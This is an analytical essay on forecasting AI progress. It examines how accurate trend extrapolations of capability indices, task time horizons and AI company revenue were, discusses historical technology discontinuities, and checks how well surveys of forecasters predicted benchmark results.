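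Part of the miss comes from the choice of start date. Cotra's starting score was already two months old, and counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release gives a forecast of 171. Epoch's interval for the slope, 13 to 18 points a year, gives a score between 167 and 171 counting from January, which is also below the actual 174. That interval reflects only uncertainty about the average rate of progress, and any single year can fall well above or below the average. Epoch's interval for a new record model at the end of 2026, 166.2 to 176.3, allows for both kinds of error and includes 174.

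**Time horizon.** Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*), 402 days before the end of 2026. The forecast starts from 4 hours 49 minutes and doubles it once for each doubling time in those 402 days.

| Doubling time | Number of doublings | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (trend since 2019) | 1.9 | 18 hours |
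| Four months (trend since 2024) | 3.3 | 47 hours |
| 89 days (METR's January 2026 estimate of the trend since 2024) | 4.5 | 110 hours |

The choice of window changes the answer by a factor of six. Cotra began with the long trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. The 24-hour median implies a doubling time of just under six months.

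By March she thought this was much too conservative. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from 12 hours in February, it would have to double roughly every three and a half months.

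Cotra, who had joined METR by then, also questioned whether the logarithmic scale would keep working. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several programmers, but they can split most month-long projects. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. If so, the measured horizon would grow faster than exponentially. She doubted this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might be a two-month task. A METR colleague suggested measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

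It may never be clear whether her original range was right. In May, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at roughly 16 hours, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) reports METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. Stronger models have come out since. The ECI allows a rough estimate of the current horizon, because five points once corresponded to about one doubling. The record score is now 24 points above Claude Opus 4.5's, which implies 4.8 doublings and a horizon of about 130 hours. This supports her revision, but the rule of thumb comes from models with horizons under five hours, far below the range where it is applied here. Naam objects to this kind of conversion, at least as a guide to real research.

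Cotra's median revenue forecast is $110 billion, 3.6 times the starting value. She describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, but that would be about $150 billion. She had a fairly steady past trend on a logarithmic scale to work from. According to calculations in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5 times.

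Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September. Their combined total was already above her median but far below her 80th percentile, without counting xAI or the last months of the year.

Many estimates had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had added 70% growth to a $40 billion baseline, using a method that suited Anthropic's accounts. The two companies calculate annualised revenue differently, so even the sum of their figures is rough.

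A wrong starting value can cause as much error as a wrong slope. Cotra forecast $17 billion for 2025, and the result was $30.5 billion. She had multiplied a 2024 figure of $4.5 billion by about 3.8, but the true 2024 figure was probably closer to $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion and removed more than half of the error.

### An error range from a random walk

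Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a trend forecast for a technology is likely to miss. They model progress as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous year's value plus an average yearly step and a random shock. They apply this model to the logarithm of a technology's cost, but it can also describe an index such as the ECI.

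Shocks in a random walk are permanent. If a new model is five points better than the trend predicted, all later forecasts are five points higher. By contrast, someone who fits a straight line through all the data treats the extra five points as temporary and expects progress to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

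The forecaster makes two kinds of error. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly steps used to estimate the average step, and t the number of years ahead.

- New shocks will arrive. Each adds K² to the variance of the forecast, so after t years they add K²t.
- The estimated average step will be somewhat wrong. As the mean of m noisy steps, it has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large, which adds K²t²/m.

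The total is:

variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

The standard error is the square root of this. Suppose K is 4 ECI points and the forecaster has two years of data since the rate last changed.

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the wrong slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 48 | 72 | 11.0 points |

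Over one year, most of the uncertainty comes from new shocks, so a longer history would help only a little. Over three years, most of it comes from not knowing the trend's slope. The 2026 miss was ordinary by this standard, since 174 is about 5 points above Cotra's forecast.

The formula requires the forecaster to know K already. If K has to be estimated from the same m steps, Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which gives more weight to large errors. The variance factor is 2 with five years of data, and the adjustment doesn't work with three years or fewer. A forecaster with two years of AI data therefore has to get K from somewhere else, such as shorter steps or other technologies.

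The derivation also assumes that the average step never changes, that the shocks follow a bell curve with constant spread, and that one year's shock is unrelated to the next. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence against the last assumption, because good years for a technology tended to follow other good years. They give a version of the formula in which part of each shock carries over to the next year. If half carries over, the standard error in the example is slightly lower for a one-year forecast, at 4.6 points, but higher for a three-year forecast, at 12.5.

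They tested the method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each technology, they chose past dates, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each date, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. After adjusting for how noisy each technology's costs were, the forecast errors followed roughly the same distribution for all of them. The method lets a forecaster attach probabilities to outcomes, such as a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

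Trends sometimes broke in these data. Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks separately, but the measured errors include their effects, and forecasts were still useful. However, the sample makes trend forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would have been in practice. The researchers dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the costs of those 13 hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop.

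A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with forecasts that link cost to the total amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. If this also holds for AI, forecasts based on growth in computing power and forecasts based on time alone will tend to be wrong together, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

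### How noisy is AI progress?

K matters more than anything else in the formula for a one-year forecast. It can be roughly estimated from leading models' ECI scores since September 2024. The table compares the rise from each model to the next with the rise expected at 14 points a year. Where only the month of a release is given, the calculation uses an approximate date.

| Model | Date | ECI | Actual rise | Expected rise | Difference |
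|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | | | |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 | −1.0 |
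| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 3.5 | 3.1 | +0.4 |
| Best public models | Late November 2026 | 174 | 8 | 3.2 | +4.8 |

The squared differences add up to about 41 over 2.2 years, or 18.6 a year, and the square root of that gives a K of 4.3 points. Without the last row, K would be 3.0. More than half the total comes from one autumn, so the estimate could easily change again.

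Some of this noise is measurement error. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. If a model's score is too high by chance, the step up to it looks too large and the next step looks too small. The differences from o1 to GPT-5 alternate between positive and negative, as we would expect if measurement error played a large part.

Data from other technologies suggests a much larger K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with yearly shocks about three-quarters the size of the yearly improvement. At that ratio, an index that gains 14 points a year would have a K of almost 11. For transistors, the shocks were about half the size of the improvement, which would give a K of 7. The ECI may be steadier because it averages many benchmarks and takes the best result from several competing companies.

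The choice of K has a large effect on the forecast's range. Suppose the central forecast is a 14-point rise in the index, from 174 in late November 2026 to 188 a year later. With a K of 4, the 80% interval runs from 182 to 194. With a K of 11, it runs from about 171 to 205, which includes a year with no progress. AI's own record deserves more weight over a single year, since shocks of 11 points would probably have left larger gaps in the table. But two years contain few independent shocks, so an interval somewhat wider than 182 to 194 is sensible.

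The centre of the interval is also uncertain. Epoch's straight line reaches 184 at the end of 2027, because it treats the recent gain as a deviation from the trend. With the same slope, a random walk starting from 174 in late November 2026 reaches about 189 by then. Farmer and Lafond's method also re-estimates the slope, using only the first and last values. From September 2024 to November 2026, the average gain was 17 points a year, which gives a forecast of about 193. All three forecasts extend a recent trend, but the highest and lowest differ by more than half a year of progress.

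### Why people's ranges are too narrow

People who give a range often consider how far the outcome might stray from their chosen trend, but forget that they might have chosen the wrong trend. Cotra's range for the time horizon, 15 to 40 hours, corresponds to doubling times between about 130 and 245 days. The trend since 2024, a doubling every four months, implied 47 hours, which is just outside her range, although she knew that growth might have sped up. She gave only a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours, and so less than that to 47 hours or more.

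Cotra's range also left little room for measurement error. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. If the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, METR's 60% interval would span about 1.6 doublings. Cotra's 60% range spans only 1.4, though it also had to cover uncertainty about a year of progress. She may have been thinking more of the true horizon than the reported one, since she expected METR to struggle to measure anything near 40 hours.

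Her revenue range was much wider, with a high end five times the low end. Revenue for 2025 had just come in at almost twice her forecast, which may have made large errors easier for her to imagine.

Statistical methods can be overconfident for a similar reason. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which forecasters set their ranges by how closely a model fitted past data, and the ranges came out too narrow. A model usually fits the data used to build it better than it fits future data. Farmer and Lafond avoided this problem by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened later.

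The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before anyone knew the outcomes. In a survey described in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including ones about laundry robots, the value of AI companies and the chance of a catastrophe. He asked them to answer with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the correct answers.

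On one question, readers gave 90% ranges for the share of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. They could have answered 0% to 100% and been certain of being right, but most gave narrow ranges. About 90% of the ranges should contain the true answer on average if they are well calibrated, but they overlapped so little that no possible answer was inside more than half of them. Carlini writes that readers were overconfident on all the questions, whether they expected AGI soon or thought language models would never be useful.

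People whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time would need to make them about 2.4 times as wide, because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 2.4 times as wide as the middle 50%. Experienced forecasters may need a smaller correction, since Carlini's readers chose to take part and some may never have given a 90% range before.

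## How often does progress jump off its trend?

A forecaster can widen the range to allow for ordinary mistakes, but still needs to estimate how often a single step brings far more progress than the trend predicted. AI's record is too short for counting such rare events. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which leaves about four years of good data. Researchers have therefore looked for jumps in the history of older technologies.

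### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is a long-running search of this kind, last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers collected examples that looked like sudden progress from their own knowledge, web searches and public suggestions. For each example they chose a measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical data on it. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. The blog post announcing the results, Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as 37 at the start but 38 in its summary.

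AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / previous yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention then raises it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. For quantities that grow exponentially, the researchers compare the new value with an exponential trend instead.

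A jump counts as "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value falls outside it. Robustness is a subjective judgement. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contain at least one such jump.

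Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump off the trend. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They relied on a newly discovered physical process, and the United States spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing them.

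The transatlantic flight of 1919 was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they lacked the range to cross an ocean, so their progress didn't show up in the transatlantic record until then. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have flown that far. She thinks an observer could have predicted the similar jump from missiles by watching rockets improve faster than planes.

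The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend is treated as linear or exponential. But warships of the period had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that captures this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Many famous inventions produced no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in the trends AI Impacts examined. Penicillin, for example, didn't produce one in American deaths from syphilis. Neither of the two AI trends had one. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years old.

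Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends had 4.6 jumps of ten years or more on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A score on one AI test resembles a single feature, while the ECI is closer to a measure of overall performance. If the pattern carries over to AI, we should expect more jumps on individual tests than on the ECI.

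The superconductor is an example of a jump followed by a change of rate. Its discovery in 1987 equalled 140 years of progress, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise the probability of faster progress afterwards.

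### Why 32% is too high

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% can't be the share for technologies in general. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events came from three trends, all about the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers also examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest, which would bias the share downward.

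Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had suggested examples to AI Impacts, tried to avoid this selection. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a discontinuity he rated "big".

Sempere relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article and his own judgement. He chose not to require data because requiring good data can exclude real jumps. For example, AI Impacts doesn't count the fall in book prices after the printing press as a robust jump, because the earlier price trend is unclear. But Sempere acknowledges that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

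AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. He rated seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three, all of them large and robust. This roughly matches Sempere's guess that a third of his 12 would pass the stricter test, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%).

Another objection is that the items on his list vary greatly in breadth. Robotics contains many separate technologies, so it has many more chances to include a jump than condoms do. AI is also a broad field, so a jump somewhere within it is much more likely than a jump in its overall progress.

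A more basic criticism of both studies is that almost anything can look gradual with enough hindsight and archival research, including the number of cases in a pandemic. For some purposes, it matters more whether the people who had to respond saw the change coming. Someone forecasting the ECI can ignore this criticism because they are predicting the index itself, but it matters for anyone preparing for the effects of AI.

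### From a share of trends to a yearly rate

To turn the 32% into a yearly chance, we need to know how many years each trend covers. If every trend covers T years and the chance of a jump, p, is the same each year, then:

1 − (1 − p)^T = 0.32, so p = 1 − 0.68^(1/T)

| Years covered by each trend | Yearly chance of a large, robust jump |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 400 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

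The real trends range from a few years of image-recognition results to thousands of years of building heights. AI Impacts calculated the rate of jumps for each trend, and these rates averaged about 0.1% a year. Pooling all the years gives a lower rate, about 0.02%, because a few trends contribute thousands of years with poor data.

Sempere also arrived at about 0.1% a year. Counting from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 88 years. That is about 1% a year for technologies that ever have one, and he multiplied it by his guess that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust one. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the yearly rate to 2%, which gives 0.6% a year. He admits he had no principled method for this adjustment, and that such rates might apply only while people do the research.

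These rates are hard to apply to AI, whose trends are only a few years old. AI Impacts counts a jump as large if it equals at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. On the ECI, at 14 points a year, that would be 1,400 points, while the whole climb from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the record of November 2026 is about 50. No AI model could realistically produce a jump that large. AI Impacts also ignored jumps of less than ten years, but a jump of one or two years would still ruin a forecast for 2027.

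Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often jumps happen. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points in its trends were large, robust jumps. Epoch AI lists 12 new ECI records in the 21 months after the first reasoning model, or about seven a year. If each had a 1.4% chance of being a comparable jump, the yearly chance would be about 9%, compared with about 0.1% when counting by calendar year. Neither figure is a usable probability for 2027, and the gap between them suggests that we can learn little from the historical studies about how likely a jump is.

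### Jumps on the ECI

AI Impacts' formula still works for much smaller jumps. The table shows the result in months for five ECI records that people might regard as jumps. The calculation uses the older rate of 6 to 8 points a year for o1-mini, the first reasoning model, and 14 points a year for the others.

| Model | Date used | Record before | New score | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 130.0 | 136.6 | 7 to 11 months |
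| o3 | December 2024 (announcement) | 142.7 | 147.1 | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | about 1 month behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 162.5 | 166 | on trend |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166 | about 174 | about 4 months |

The scores up to Claude Fable 5 are from Epoch's table. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, attributes the November record to Claude Fable 5.2. None of the five models was a full year ahead of the trend. Steps equal to four months or more of progress have come about once a year since September 2024, though the count depends on how we date o3. Measurement error could account for much of a four-month step, because the 90% intervals for individual scores are typically several points wide.

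### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's evidence for a change of rate comes from comparing how well different curves predict progress. For each of four measures of AI capability, it fitted eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that keep getting steeper. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves match the data they were fitted to.

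On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-time gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress in 2024 therefore seems to have both jumped and sped up, the combination Grace found in older technologies. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the speed-up may have been gradual. The method in Epoch AI's paper on the ECI also assumes a single break, although real accelerations may be more continuous.

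The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that showed a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

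Reasoning models may not fully explain the speed-up. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages two very different periods. The best of these models gained 3.8 points between March 2023 and June 2024, or 3 a year, then 7.6 points in the eight months to February 2025, or 11 a year. A general speed-up in the spring or summer of 2024 would explain this better than reasoning alone. It would also fit Epoch's other analysis, which puts the break in April, several months before o1-mini. But GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, and if its true value is near the bottom of its 90% interval, the earlier rate was about 7 points a year.

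The essay *General capability* makes the more basic objection that the spacing of the ECI's scale comes from modelling assumptions, so equal gains in score aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. It compares this to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that benchmarks depend heavily on the models being tested. For instance, people tend to write tests that current models can nearly pass, and companies then train for those tests. METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time, and Epoch found a speed-up there too, though a smaller one of 40%. That makes it less likely that the ECI's scale created the whole speed-up, but both measures draw heavily on programming tasks.

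Whether a new rate will last depends partly on its cause. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that AI can't have caused the 2024 speed-up by helping researchers, because the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI tools were good enough to help. He suggests that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, in which case the fast period would be temporary. That remains possible, but by September 2026 the ECI had been rising at its new rate for two years, and its next record was above the trend.

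### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, up from a previous best of about 2%. This was certainly a jump on that test, as the odds of solving a problem rose about sixteenfold in a single announcement.

On the ECI, whether o3 was a jump depends on whether models are dated by release or announcement. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, and it scored 4.4 points higher. The trend predicted a gain of 4.6 points over that period, so by release date there was no jump. But OpenAI had announced o3 only days after o1 came out, so by announcement date the gain came about four months early.

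Even 4.4 points seems too small to explain the FrontierMath result. Judging by the two small versions of GPT-5 that Epoch tested, a rise from 2% to 25% takes about nine ECI points. But o3 was 12.8 points above the best non-reasoning model of October 2024. Most likely, almost the whole benefit of reasoning models appeared in FrontierMath scores at once, while it appeared in the ECI in stages, with o1-mini, o1 and o3.

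### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at the test's launch in March 2026. Less than six months later, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

An intermediate score of about 30%, from Claude Opus 5 in late July, makes the rise look much less sudden. Converted to odds, the best score grew extremely fast, roughly tripling each month from March to July, and continued at about the same pace from July to September. However, a score as low as 0.5% is too imprecise for a close comparison, and three points can't establish a trend.

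Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a different set-up, which used features OpenAI designed to help the model keep track of what it had done. The gap of 37 percentage points between its two scores is larger than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra on the standard set-up. Someone who compared the 0.5% from March with the 99.9% from September would count the change in set-up as progress in AI.

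Over the same six months, the ECI record rose 7.4 points, from 158.6 to 166, compared with the 7 points expected from the trend. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks like the one on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which also came during ordinary progress on the index. The ARC-AGI-3 rise may also have been partly due to the test being new in March, when companies had not yet had time to train for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

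Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify, and opinions about it have changed as more data has come in. The analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the model gained more than eight months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Wiblin puts the gain at six months of progress in three. According to the analysis, if the higher speed lasted, the 80% time horizon would double every one to two months instead of every three to four.

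Wiblin favoured a jump because the model was rumoured to have about five times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as Anthropic's earlier Opus models. He expects every company to train a new largest model every year or two, with a similar jump each time. If he is right, each company's trend regularly includes jumps of a few months' progress. The record across all companies would be smoother, unless they all jump at the same time.

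Public data from the summer fit this view. Claude Fable 5, the version of the Mythos model that Anthropic released in June, scored 4.8 points more on Epoch's index than Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier. That is about four months of progress for Anthropic. But Fable 5 scored only 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April, so the highest score from any company was slightly behind its trend. The step also looked small on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a gain of 5.7% over Opus 4.8 on that index.

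METR's autumn investigation was evidence that the rate of progress had changed. According to Globaia, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen about 29 a year since. METR had scores for three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A single jump in the spring would not by itself have kept those models on the steeper line. The estimated speed-up has also grown with each set of results. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, and later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9.

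But when METR added other companies' models to the data, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR thinks this figure is more accurate if Anthropic was simply behind in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

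I would be too confident if I relied only on one company's private scores, but the public index can help show in 2027 whether progress has sped up. From 174 in November 2026, the index would rise in six months to about 181 at the old rate, about 184 at 1.4 times that rate, and about 188 at twice that rate. If the past two years are a guide, ordinary shocks over six months have a standard deviation of about 3 points. A doubled rate should therefore be distinguishable from the old one by late spring, while an apparent speed-up of 1.4 times could still be luck.

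## How accurate have surveys of forecasters been?

Cotra's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low for the ECI and revenue, and probably for the time horizon. One person's errors may be bad luck, but since 2022 researchers have asked similar questions of hundreds of people at a time, and we can now check many of their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process lasting four months, in which participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They could change their answers until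 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had a known answer. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
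| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected too little progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this exaggerates how badly they did because the outcomes were related. Better language models raised the results on all four, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong each time.

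Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before, on a smaller scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI did far better on tests such as MATH than either superforecasters or AI experts had thought likely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closer to how often things happened, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

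Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on two climate technologies, which suggests they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on these climate questions.

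### Why simple rules beat most participants

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, a no-change forecast and a trend forecast.

This differs from the results on AI, where a no-change forecast underestimates progress even more than the superforecasters did. The difference arises because many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who allow for some change on such questions incur a small penalty each time, and the penalties add up.

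Suppose, for example, that four questions are about AI developments that happened and 34 are about other events that didn't. A forecaster gives each AI development a 10% chance and each of the other events a 20% chance, while the no-change rule gives every event a 0% chance. The penalty on each question is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

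| | Four AI developments | 34 other events | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | 34 × 0.2² = 1.36 | 4.60 |
| No-change rule | 4 × 1² = 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The rule wins overall despite doing worse on AI, so its success in the real tournament is no reason to predict that AI will stand still. We also can't conclude from the total that the trend algorithm did well on the AI questions.

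The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. If selected forecasters only roughly matched the trend after hundreds of hours of debate, a single forecaster needs a good reason to depart from it.

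### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had heard about the survey on X or through AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Few groups expected such fast progress, so this survey helps test whether the errors of 2022 came simply from asking people who doubted AI.

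| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing Python software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
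| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The share for OSWorld may be slightly out of date, since Epoch later raised the recorded result.

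The median forecast beat a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. It was nearly exact on two of them, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, respondents expected the odds of solving a task to triple, but they rose more than eightfold. Epoch gives two likely reasons for the underestimate. Some respondents talked about how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish results suggesting their models could carry out cyberattacks.

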